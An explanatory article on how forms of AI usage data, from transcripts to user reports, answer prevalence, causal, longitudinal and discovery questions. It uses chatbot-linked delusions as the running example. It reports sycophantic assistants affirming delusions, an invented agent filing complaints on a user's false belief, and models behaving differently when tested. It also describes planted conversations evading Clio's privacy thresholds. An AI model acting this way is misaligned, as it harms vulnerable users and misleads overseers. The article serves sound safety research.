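# Which form of AI usage data can answer which safety question

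## The six forms of usage data

Usage data is any record of how people or programs use a deployed AI system, from the full text of a conversation to a single summary count. A deployed system is one that real users can reach, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, rather than a model being tested inside the company that built it. Safety researchers, auditors and policymakers try to answer four kinds of question with these records: prevalence (how common something is), causal (what causes it), longitudinal (how it changes over time for the same users) and discovery (what is happening that nobody has yet defined or looked for). The records come in six forms: raw transcripts, classifier flags, cluster summaries, agent telemetry, survey-linked panels and user reports. Each form keeps a different part of what happened and reduces users' privacy to some extent.

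### What a deployed system records, and who holds it

An ordinary chat produces data beyond its text. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the prompts and files a user submits, the network address and time of each request, the features used, the type of device, and any feedback on a reply. An agent feature lets the assistant act in other software by opening web pages, filling in forms or running code, and it adds a record of those actions.

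These records last for different lengths of time. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes deleted chats on its consumer plans from storage within 30 days. If its automated systems have flagged a chat as a breach of the usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. A count of flags can therefore last up to five years longer than the conversations needed to check it.

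The developer holds the widest set of records, but the rules governing them vary. Many companies build their own products on a developer's model through an API, an interface by which one program calls another. For these products, OpenAI's customer agreements govern the content instead of its privacy policy. The business customer may keep its own logs, and it knows what its product is for, which the developer may not. An employer that provides ChatGPT through a business account can have its administrators read what staff type. Anthropic may anonymise a business customer's data for research only if the contract permits it, so studies of consumer accounts can easily miss what people do at work. Users can also export their whole ChatGPT history from the settings. Such exports make data donation possible, in which users give researchers their own history from a service.

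### Why laboratory tests cannot replace it

Developers and outside testers already probe models for harmful behaviour, often by red-teaming, which means trying to provoke bad output. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, argued that such tests show which harms are possible but not which ones occur in practice. One of its examples was Google's decision to stop its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections. Chatbots had been giving out wrong voting information, so the block plausibly kept some people from being misinformed. But it also withheld correct answers, and without figures on how many people used Gemini for election questions, nobody outside Google could tell which effect was larger.

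Some testers replace the human with a second model that plays the user. The Center for Humane Technology, a US advocacy group, objects that nobody knows how closely these simulated users resemble real ones. It adds that finding out would require a large set of real conversations, which the simulation was meant to make unnecessary. Leading models can also increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use and change their behaviour when tested.

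A test of a single session also cannot show how a person's use changes over months. The same group, which advised the lawyers for Adam Raine's family, cites his case. Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at sixteen. According to the court filings, he began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and came to confide in it over the following months.

Laboratory tests still have one clear advantage over usage data, because an experimenter can vary one thing while holding the rest fixed, and can do so before release. A chat log also doesn't establish what the user intended. Nicholas gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot to write an email requesting an overdue payment. The user could be a fraudster or a person embarrassed to chase an acquaintance for money, and the text would look the same.

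### One case in six records

This case and its numbers are invented. A man who lives alone starts to suspect that his neighbours are watching him. Over three weeks he has 41 conversations with an assistant. In the first, he asks about a knocking sound behind a wall. By day 9 he is describing a parked van and the times lights go on across the street, and the assistant replies that the pattern is consistent with surveillance. From then on, it replies as if the neighbours are watching him. On day 20 he asks the assistant's agent feature to report them. It fills in a complaint form on the city housing authority's website with their names and submits it after he clicks to approve.

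A *raw transcript* is the full text of a conversation between a user and an AI system. With all 41 transcripts, a reader could find the message in which surveillance first comes up, see whether the man or the assistant raised it, and compare the replies of day 3 with those of day 12. The transcripts don't show what happened away from the screen, such as whether anyone was in fact watching him or whether he had stopped sleeping, nor whether he would have come to believe he was being watched anyway. Unless the transcripts carry a common user label, the researcher has 41 unconnected conversations, most of them unremarkable.

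A *classifier flag* is a label that an automated model puts on a message, conversation or user. The developer later adds these labels up into counts. Suppose the developer runs a classifier for signs of delusion and it flags six of the man's 41 conversations. The monthly total then counts him as six conversations or as one user, depending on the unit. The total doesn't include the text of the conversations, so nobody can tell from it whether the assistant encouraged the belief or questioned it. If the developer runs classifiers only for weapons, fraud and self-harm, the man probably isn't counted at all.

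*Cluster summaries* are machine-written descriptions of groups of similar conversations, which a developer releases only if the group is large enough. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how the company's tool, Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio), produces them. Claude reads a sample of conversations and answers a fixed set of questions about each one, such as what task the user is working on. The tool groups similar answers, Claude writes a short description of each group, and the tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. The man's conversations would probably fall into different groups. One might be grouped with requests for advice on noisy neighbours and another with formal complaints to public bodies, while the rest might never enter the sample. If several hundred other people were having conversations like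 his, a group about being watched could appear without anyone looking for it. Even then, the summaries would not connect his conversations over the three weeks, because the tool does not follow individual people.

*Agent telemetry* is a structured record of what an AI agent did: tool calls (its requests to other software), durations, approvals, interruptions and errors. For day 20, it might show a four-minute browser session with 14 tool calls, one rejected form field, one approval and one successful submission. This is stronger evidence that the complaint was sent than the assistant's chat messages, because software logs each action as it happens. In its research on the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic used telemetry to check labels that a model had assigned by reading transcripts. Over 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as creating or modifying code had code changes in the telemetry.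 Telemetry doesn't record the reason for an action, so a complaint about imaginary surveillance looks much like one about a broken boiler.

In a *survey-linked panel*, researchers link consenting users' usage records to their survey answers, often from repeated surveys. If the man had enrolled, he would have answered questions about sleep, loneliness and trust in other people before the first conversation and again a month later, and researchers could compare any change in his answers with what he and the assistant wrote. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used a simple version of such data, with only one survey. Its 1,057 paid participants in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories and stated their age bracket, gender and country. A panel has no data on people who don't join, and a man who thinks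 his neighbours are spying on him is unlikely to join a study that collects his conversations.

A *user report* is a complaint, rating, incident submission or testimony that a user or bystander chose to send. The man is satisfied and sends only a thumbs-up on day 9. The informative report comes from one of the neighbours, who hears from a housing officer that an AI system filed the complaint and writes to the developer. Her letter describes what the complaint did to the people it named, which is missing from the chat and the telemetry. But she knows nothing about the preceding weeks, and the developer cannot tell from one letter how many other people could have written the same.

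### Basic privacy ideas

All six records concern real people, including some, like the neighbours, who never used the system. In EU law, *personal data* is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on that law, adopted a draft test of identifiability in July 2026. Under its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a person is identifiable if someone could distinguish them from others, by means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and could treat them differently as a result. Whether data is personal can therefore depend on who holds it. A conversation filed under an account number is personal data for the developer, which can look up the account, but may be anonymous for an independent university that cannot.

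*Removing identifiers* means deleting names, addresses, account numbers and the like. *Trust No Bot* (2024) documents identifiable details about users and other people in WildChat, a public dataset of a million conversations between users and GPT models. Zaman and Garimella found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million donated messages. They then removed the messages in which users described their own demographics and had a language model guess those demographics from the rest. The model's weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with both wrong guesses and missed cases, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. But it mistook half of the women for men and got the age bracket wrong for every user aged 45 or above. Place names may have helped it guess the country, since the methods section describes name detection as part of a separate audit, not as a filter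 on this test. Correctly guessing someone's gender and country also falls far short of identifying them.

*Re-identification* means linking a record without identifiers back to a particular person. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, tried this on interviews that Anthropic had published with some details redacted. Of 125 interviews with scientists, 24 mentioned published work, and a language model with web search found the publications behind six of those 24. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than half a dollar. Some of the publications were theses with a single author, which identified the interviewee. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of raw transcripts and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". The interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a research project, so these texts were easier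 to trace than most chats. But anybody who lives on a street could easily identify the person who wrote three weeks of messages about one van and that stretch of street.

*Aggregation* replaces individual records with totals, averages or group descriptions. It can still reveal an individual's data when totals overlap. In an example from the EDPB, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year between them, while an internal report says that there are six engineers and that a team of five of them costs €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. A common defence is an *aggregation threshold*, the minimum number of users or conversations that a group must contain before the developer releases it. Subtraction can sometimes defeat this too. In an example from Anthropic, 70 of 100 conversations show low frustration and 29 show medium, so the one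 suppressed conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it exposes something about an identifiable person, group or organisation. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on synthetic medical chats in a local copy of Clio, in which planted conversations got past both the size threshold and the automatic redaction.

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a developer releases. The developer adds random noise so that including or leaving out any one person changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. Stronger protection makes the results less detailed. In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) reported fewer and less precise groups of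 conversations as they strengthened the protection.

### The gap in access

In 2024 Nicholas described a "use case information gap" in which AI companies let outsiders test their products but didn't show them how people used them. The gap has since narrowed. In August 2026 Anthropic described two options for outside researchers. They can read developers' published analyses, which are based on real usage but often address the developer's questions, or they can study public datasets however they like, though these lean towards casual use. Anthropic had just run a pilot in which three outside groups each studied their own questions using about 250,000 Claude conversations. The groups received aggregated results but no transcripts, and the samples came only from consumer plans.

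The pilot also indicated how much WildChat's casual lean matters. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check the answers, and some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations. The Center for Humane Technology lists other limits of WildChat: many of its conversations are with obsolete models, and people who are happy to share their chats may differ from those who are not. The man with the neighbours is unlikely to have shared his. A developer's own analysis could include him, but only if someone there had asked a question that his conversations could help answer.

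## Stating the safety question before choosing data

The example of the man who suspects his neighbours is invented, but people do worry that chatbots make their users delusional. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, has documented almost 300 cases in which users became convinced of outlandish beliefs after long exchanges with a chatbot. According to the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, read about "AI psychosis" in the news and expected a wave of patients in his clinic, but it never came. These accounts don't necessarily conflict. The 300 cases suggest that the problem exists and Torous's experience suggests that it is uncommon, but neither shows whether chatbots cause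 it.

A researcher has to separate these questions before asking for data, because each needs different records. Hernán, Hsu and Healy (2018), in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right*, make the same point about health research. They separate describing the world, predicting one feature of it from others, and estimating what would have happened had the world been different. Applied to delusions, the four kinds of safety question might read:

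- **Prevalence:** What share of an assistant's users show signs of delusional belief in a given month?
- **Causal:** Would fewer of those users hold such beliefs if the assistant had challenged them instead of agreeing?
- **Longitudinal:** Do the same users become more convinced over months of use?
- **Discovery:** What kinds of delusional conversation are taking place that nobody has yet described?

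### What the data must contain

Answering a prevalence question requires a known denominator (the total number of people or records in which cases could have occurred) and a random sample from it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had both in *Who's in Charge?*. They sampled 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 and used language models to rate them for "reality distortion potential". The models rated 0.076% of the conversations as severe, meaning that the assistant confirmed a delusional belief or supplied fabricated information.

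*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) found delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages. The 391,562 messages came from 19 people, all of whom had reported psychological harm from chatbots or had family members who did. The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. The 15.5% therefore cannot be used to estimate how common delusional thinking is in the messages of chatbot users in general.

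Answering a causal question requires data with a comparison group and a measured outcome. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched health records and classed 28 patients as having AI psychosis, meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 24 of the 28 cases appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The timing fits a causal explanation, since that model was known for sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user), but it could also reflect the growing number of chatbot users and the fact that the months after the release make up more than half of the study period. The researchers had no comparable group of patients who had used a less sycophantic model. They judged that the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of cases and had rarely set off new ones, but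 they based this on their reading of clinicians' notes.

A formal model can show that a cause is possible. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* presents a model in which even a user who weighs evidence perfectly can spiral into a false belief. The chatbot can cause this without lying, by selecting only true facts that support what the user already thinks. The model can't show how often this happens to real people, and neither can case reports. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that such reports can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

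A strong predictor need not be a cause. Hernán and colleagues point out that a past hospital admission helps to predict which heart-failure patients will die, but that no one would propose withholding admission to prevent deaths. Moore and colleagues found that chatbots claimed to be sentient more often in longer conversations, and they accept that the claims could prolong a conversation or result from its length. Comparing only conversations of equal length may make the result more misleading. Among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked die less often than the others, so adjusting for birth weight can make smoking look protective. This error arises because smoking affects birth weight, as sycophancy may affect conversation length. Researchers therefore need a view of what causes what before deciding which variables to request.

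A longitudinal question needs a stable identifier, a label that connects the records of one user or deployment over time. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know whether disempowerment, their term for distorted beliefs, values or actions, had become more common. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for too short a time to measure this, so the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year. But the researchers did not follow individuals, and the people who sent ratings in December may have differed from those who sent them in January. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The monthly rate could therefore have risen without any individual user getting worse.

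Discovery requires open text that no one has already filtered by preset categories. Five members of the team that studied the 19 chat logs read samples of all the logs they had and three logs in full, then drew up 53 candidate codes and refined them to 28. In *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the Vanderbilt researchers instead searched for keywords such as "ChatGPT" and "AI" and sorted the cases into four categories they had chosen beforehand. That search might have missed a clinician's note about "an app that answers him."

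Counting conversations by preset label can also combine different behaviors. Sharma and colleagues built a classifier for users who treat the assistant as an authority over them, but descriptions of the flagged conversations showed that some users were doing the reverse and making Claude call *them* "Master".

Records that suggest a pattern are a poor test of it, because the pattern may be an accident of that sample. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) recommends splitting the documents at random, developing categories on one part, and estimating effects only on the other. A researcher who expects to both develop categories and estimate effects should request enough data for both.

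### The unit of analysis

The unit of analysis is the thing being counted, and the same events can produce very different rates depending on the unit. In the invented example below, a developer's model runs for four weeks in 20 deployments, which are separate products such as a companion app or a shopping assistant. Some replies affirm a user's delusional belief. On six occasions an agent also acts on the belief, for example by reporting the user's neighbours. A user-week is one user active in one week.

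| Unit | Total | Affected | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tool call | 50,000 | 6 | 0.012% |
| Message (assistant's replies) | 1,000,000 | 600 | 0.06% |
| Conversation | 100,000 | 120 | 0.12% |
| User-week | 25,000 | 60 | 0.24% |
| User | 10,000 | 30 | 0.30% |
| Deployment | 20 | 3 | 15% |

All six rates are correct. The message rate suits a developer who wants to know how often the model replies badly, and the user rate suits a health agency that wants to know how many people are affected. A regulator deciding which products to inspect could start with the three deployments. Conversation counts give heavy users more weight. The conversation rate would still be 0.12% if one person had 91 of the 120 affected conversations and the other 29 people had one each.

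Real figures also vary depending on whether users or messages are counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages did. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For suicide risk, they were 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, but these two figures also use different definitions. The user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

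The length of the period matters too. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, converts the 0.07% into 560,000 people a week. The total for a year would also be 560,000 if the same people showed signs every week, but about 29 million if they were different people each week. The true figure is presumably between these, but it cannot be calculated from a weekly rate alone.

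### How many records a rare event needs

Suppose a researcher reads *n* randomly chosen conversations and finds no cases. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing drug side effects, recommends the rule for samples larger than 30.

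If a reader finds no cases in 1,000 conversations, the upper limit on the true rate is 0.3% at 95% confidence, about four times the 0.076% that Sharma and colleagues found on Claude. If the true rate were 0.076%, the reader would have a 47% chance of seeing no cases in 1,000 conversations, and would need to read about 3,900 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At 99% confidence, the upper limit after finding no cases in *n* conversations is about 4.6/*n*.

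The rule also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for drug trials. If only 50 of the 1,000 conversations came from teenagers, the upper limit for teenagers would be 6%. The article also notes that official guidance advises against estimating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. For the same reason, dividing the Human Line Project's 300 cases by the number of chatbot users would not give a prevalence.

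Estimating a rate takes far more data than showing that it is below some limit. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If the researcher wants that margin to be no more than a fraction *r* of the rate itself, then

*n* ≈ 3.84(1 − *p*) / (*p* *r*²).

For a rate of 0.076% and a relative margin of 10%, the formula gives a required sample of about 505,000 conversations. That sample would contain about 384 cases, and for any rare event the number of cases determines the precision. A margin of 20% would need a quarter as many conversations, about 126,000. Sharma and colleagues estimated one rate at 0.048%, with an interval from 0.045% to 0.052%. For 1.5 million conversations, the formula gives almost exactly that interval, with a margin of about 7% of the rate.

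Both calculations assume independent records, but conversations by the same person tend to be alike. A common correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of conversations per user and ρ is the correlation between them. With invented values of *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.2, the requirement rises from 505,000 conversations to 1.4 million. The calculations also assume that every case is labelled correctly. For rare events, even a good classifier can produce more false alarms than correct detections, and a larger sample does not correct this.

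### Harm in the text and harm afterwards

A conversation can put someone at risk without harming them, and it can also lead to harm that doesn't show in the text. Sharma and colleagues therefore rated the potential for harm separately from signs that it had occurred, such as a user describing an action based on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of actual reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations. They looked for actual harm in moderate cases as well as severe ones, so comparing this figure with the 0.076% of conversations that had severe potential does not show that most severe cases led to harm.

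The researchers call their rates of actual harm a likely lower bound, since many people never return to tell the assistant what happened. That is plausible, although wrongly flagged conversations would inflate the rates. They detected no case in which a user's value judgements had actually been distorted. The rule of three would put the upper limit at two per million conversations, but only for distortion that users mention in the same conversation. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any "no harm found" result to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm and how long it followed people. This study followed users only until the conversation ended.

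Satisfaction ratings can't replace a measure of harm. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. But they rated conversations well below average when they had acted against their own values, perhaps because they often expressed regret in those conversations.

Evidence of harm that occurs later has to come from another source, such as a survey or a health record. The Vanderbilt researchers found their 28 cases among 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, a rate of 0.013%. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it, so a study of chat logs might have missed them. Health records, in turn, leave out people who never sought care and contain only what clinicians chose to write down. The first 28 cases amount to about one every six weeks at a large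 medical centre, so a psychiatrist such as Torous could easily see none in his own clinic even if the problem is real.

### A checklist before requesting data

OpenAI's 0.07% and the 0.076% from Claude look like two measurements of the same thing. But OpenAI counted users who showed signs of psychosis or mania in a week, while the Claude study counted conversations in which the assistant could have distorted someone's beliefs. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart, in *What is Your Estimand?*, a 2021 article on research methods, ask researchers to define the quantity they are after in precise terms that don't depend on any statistical model. For usage data, a researcher can do so by settling five points in writing:

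1. **Population:** Which users, products, countries and types of use count? Software development makes up about 40% of Claude conversations and carries little of the risk that Sharma and colleagues measured, so including it lowers the overall rate.
2. **Period:** What are the start and end dates, and which model versions were in use between them?
3. **Unit:** Is the rate per message, conversation, user, user-week, tool call or deployment?
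4. **Outcome:** What counts as a case, is it potential or actual harm, and would it show in the text? A discovery question leaves the definition open but should still name the area of concern.
5. **Comparison:** Is the rate to be set against another group, an earlier period or a different model? A simple prevalence question may need no comparison, but a causal one always does.

For the man's assistant, the question might be, "Among adults in the UK who used the consumer app in March, what share received at least one reply affirming a belief that someone was persecuting them, and how does that compare with the share in February, before the model changed?" The answer would show whether the rate fell. Showing that the new model caused the fall would also require a comparison with similar users who stayed on the old model in March.

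## Finding problems through user reports

Researchers are unlikely to ask how many users had a persecutory belief affirmed until someone suspects that it is happening, and that suspicion often starts with a user report. The Human Line Project was collecting accounts of harm through a form on its website by August 2025. OpenAI published its 0.07% estimate that October, and the Claude conversations behind the 0.076% estimate date from December.

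User reports can come this early because people can send them without the developer's cooperation and before anyone has defined the problem. They arrive as ratings and complaints inside a product, entries in public incident databases, flaw reports, and testimony collected by support groups.

### What reporters can see

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that the Human Line Project received between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected users wrote 95, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90. Clinicians who read the reports found delusional beliefs in 102. Much of the harm happened outside the chats, with 57% of the reports describing social isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job. Four reports described a death by suicide, which might look in a chat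 log as if the user had stopped using the product.

People who wrote about someone else often mentioned different things from people who wrote about themselves. Loss of insight, where a person no longer recognises that their beliefs may be mistaken, appeared in 60% of second-hand reports but only 22% of first-hand ones. People who have lost insight can't easily report it, and relatives may also have been writing about more severe cases. The questions on the form also matter. The form for second-hand reports asked directly about isolation, which appeared in 84% of those reports and 31% of first-hand ones. It didn't ask about past diagnoses, and only 9% of second-hand reports mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 55% of first-hand ones.

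The researchers could not verify any of the accounts. The two clinicians who coded each report disagreed about delusions in 29% of cases, perhaps because short accounts often left out how firmly the person held the belief. A third clinician settled the disagreements. Morrin and colleagues therefore present their findings as an early warning, not as evidence of how common such harm is or what causes it.

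### Incident databases and flaw reports

An incident database collects accounts of harm or near-harm involving AI, mostly from the news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, compared two of the best known. Volunteers submit articles to the AI Incident Database, and human editors check them. It held 1,460 incidents when they wrote, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of all submissions. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor held 9,218 incidents. It uses language models to sort clusters of news articles, and it may count one event twice if articles about it appear more than four days apart.

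Before an incident reaches either database, someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it, and get the record to someone who will report it. The database must then collect the report, and the report must fit its definition of an incident. If half the cases reaching each of the six steps passed it (an invented figure), only one in 64 would reach the database.

The incidents that do reach a database are not typical. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children and warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone would report. All of its incidents come from journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms, and none from a child's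 own account. According to *Scheming in the wild* (2026), reports can also take days, weeks or even months to appear in databases, so the databases suit research better than emergencies.

A flaw report describes a way a system can fail, whether or not it has harmed anyone. For example, a tester might show that an agent will send the housing authority a complaint about named people without asking for evidence. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) distinguishes collections of such weaknesses from incident databases, which record who was affected and what happened to them. If a flaw report includes the steps that produced the failure, the developer can repeat them, which is seldom possible with testimony. But the number of flaw reports doesn't measure how often systems fail, because one flaw could cause thousands of incidents or none.

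Developers can keep much fuller records of incidents on their own systems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot analyse those records while they stay inside the company, and that developers have little incentive to share some of what they find. Mengesha and colleagues note that two new laws, the EU's AI Act and California's law on frontier developers, provide for reporting serious incidents to the authorities, but neither requires the authorities to publish the reports.

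### Why a count of reports is not a rate

To calculate a risk, a researcher needs to know how many people used a product and came to no harm, and those people don't send reports. Drug-safety databases also lack this number, as *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* explains.

The proportion of cases that people report also changes over time. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people, describes how media attention can increase reports of a known side effect even if the side effect has not become more common. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) identifies this bias in the AI Incident Database, and also an opposite one, since the press may cover fewer incidents as AI becomes routine. Complaints sent to developers can also overstate the number of events, because several users may report the same one.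 The paper gives the example of the notices that OpenAI receives under the EU's Digital Services Act.

The Human Line Project's reports show how hard it is to interpret a rise in cases. In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and it extended ChatGPT's memory across chats. But the number of chatbot users was also growing, as with the Vanderbilt cases. The project's reporting form opened in August, so people whose troubles had begun recently may also have been more likely to find it and to remember the date.

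Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate growing harm from growing use. They looked for conversations in which US users sought support and a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. The researchers removed duplicates and general articles, which left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. They then used OpenAI's figures and estimates of chatbot use to calculate that about 2.4 million such conversations took place in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

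The researchers estimate that the number of conversations in which people sought this support rose from 4 million to 12 million over the same period. The share that went badly therefore fell from 60% to 33%, but the entire fall comes from OpenAI's measurements of how its models respond, which the researchers applied to every chatbot. OpenAI took those measurements in "challenging" conversations, so the 60% probably overstates how often ordinary ones went badly. The incident databases were too sparse to check either figure.

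### The proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators face the same missing denominator and still have to decide which side effects to investigate. One method is the proportional reporting ratio, which the UK's medicines regulator uses, according to *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*. It compares the share of reports about one drug that mention a given side effect with the same share for all other drugs. The method can be applied to AI models in the same way, as in this invented example:

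| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | Total | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Model A | 40 | 360 | 400 | 10.0% |
| All other models | 60 | 1,740 | 1,800 | 3.3% |

The ratio is (40/400) / (60/1,800) = 3.0. Its 95% confidence interval is

exp(ln 3.0 ± 1.96 × √(1/40 − 1/400 + 1/60 − 1/1,800)),

or about 2.0 to 4.4. *Baricitinib in chronic kidney disease*, a drug-safety study, counts a result as a signal if there are at least three reports and the lower limits of this ratio and of a similar measure, the reporting odds ratio, are both above 1. Model A meets that standard.

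The result means that delusions make up three times as large a share of the reports about Model A, not that its users are three times as likely to become delusional. If a news story had prompted 25 of the 40 reports, the ratio without them would be 1.2. If a billing fault had instead brought in 800 extra complaints about Model A, the ratio would be 1.0 with the same number of delusion reports. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* therefore treats such comparisons as a source of hypotheses that researchers have to test with other methods.

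The method also needs a database that takes many kinds of complaint. A support group for people harmed by chatbots is a poor source because it receives few of the ordinary complaints that provide the background rate. The design of its report form may also distort comparisons between products. The Human Line Project's form for second-hand reports listed ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI and JanitorAI as options, and anyone reporting another product had to type its name. ChatGPT accounted for 68% of the 185 reports, and Morrin and colleagues think this may reflect its market share.

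### Capture-recapture

A second method, capture-recapture, estimates how many cases nobody has reported. It comes from biology, where researchers catch, tag and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch have tags. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) mentions its use in estimating the number of software faults, and *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) applies a modern version to deaths in the Gaza conflict.

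Suppose a support group has a list of 120 people harmed by a chatbot, a complaints service has a list of 80, and 16 people are on both. (These numbers are invented.) The support group has therefore reached 16 of the 80 people on the other list, or 20%. If it has also reached 20% of all cases, the total is 120 / 0.20 = 600. In general,

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *n*₁₂,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *n*₁₂ is the number of people on both. The two lists contain 184 different people, so the estimate implies another 416 whom neither organisation knows about.

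The calculation assumes that the affected population stays the same while the lists are compiled and that the researcher matches people correctly. If the researcher missed 4 of the 16 matches, the estimate would rise to 800. The calculation also assumes independence, meaning that being on one list does not make a person more or less likely to be on the other.

Lists of user reports will often not be independent. Suppose eight of the 16 shared people complained only because the support group had told them to. Without them, the second list would have 72 people, eight of them shared, and the estimate would be 1,080. This could easily happen. Moore and colleagues obtained some of their chat logs through the Human Line Project, so their participants and the project's members are not independent lists. The two incident databases probably draw on many of the same news stories, so comparing them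 would also tend to give too low a total.

*Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) distinguishes this kind of dependence from unequal chances of being listed. A confident English speaker with a supportive family might appear on both lists while an isolated person appears on neither, which again makes the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high if people who have filed one complaint see no reason to file another, because the overlap will then be too small. If nobody appears on both lists, the formula divides by zero. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019) develops methods for studies with three or more lists in which some pairs have no overlap.

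Even a perfect calculation leaves out people who had no chance of being on either list. For example, the man who thinks his neighbours are watching him is pleased with his assistant, so he would not contact a support group or a complaints service.

### Harms that users approve of

The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied give an idea of how many harmful conversations complaints might miss. Their sample contained 563,612 rated conversations with Claude, about 43,000 from each month between October 2024 and October 2025 and fewer from November. The rise in disempowerment potential described earlier was sharpest around June 2025, and the researchers considered several explanations for it.

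The rate of disempowerment potential in rated conversations may have risen because people were rating conversations on different subjects. The share on risky subjects such as mental health and relationships did grow, but the rate also rose within those subjects, so the change in subjects cannot be the whole explanation. The release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which roughly coincided with the increase, may also have contributed. But the rate climbed over several months instead of jumping when the models came out, which suggests that the releases were not the only cause.

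Signs that users were vulnerable, for example because of a personal crisis, also became more common. The researchers doubt that users' lives were getting steadily worse, so the remaining possibilities are that users became more open about their troubles or that the mix of people sending ratings changed.

The mix of ratings could also have changed because the models improved. If fewer people press thumbs-down over basic errors, all other conversations, including the disempowering ones, make up a larger share of the ratings. Consistent with this, the share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. However, a drop in thumbs-down ratings alone would have raised the rate of disempowerment potential by only about a tenth, which seems too little to explain a sharp increase. Sharma and colleagues could not determine how much each factor contributed.

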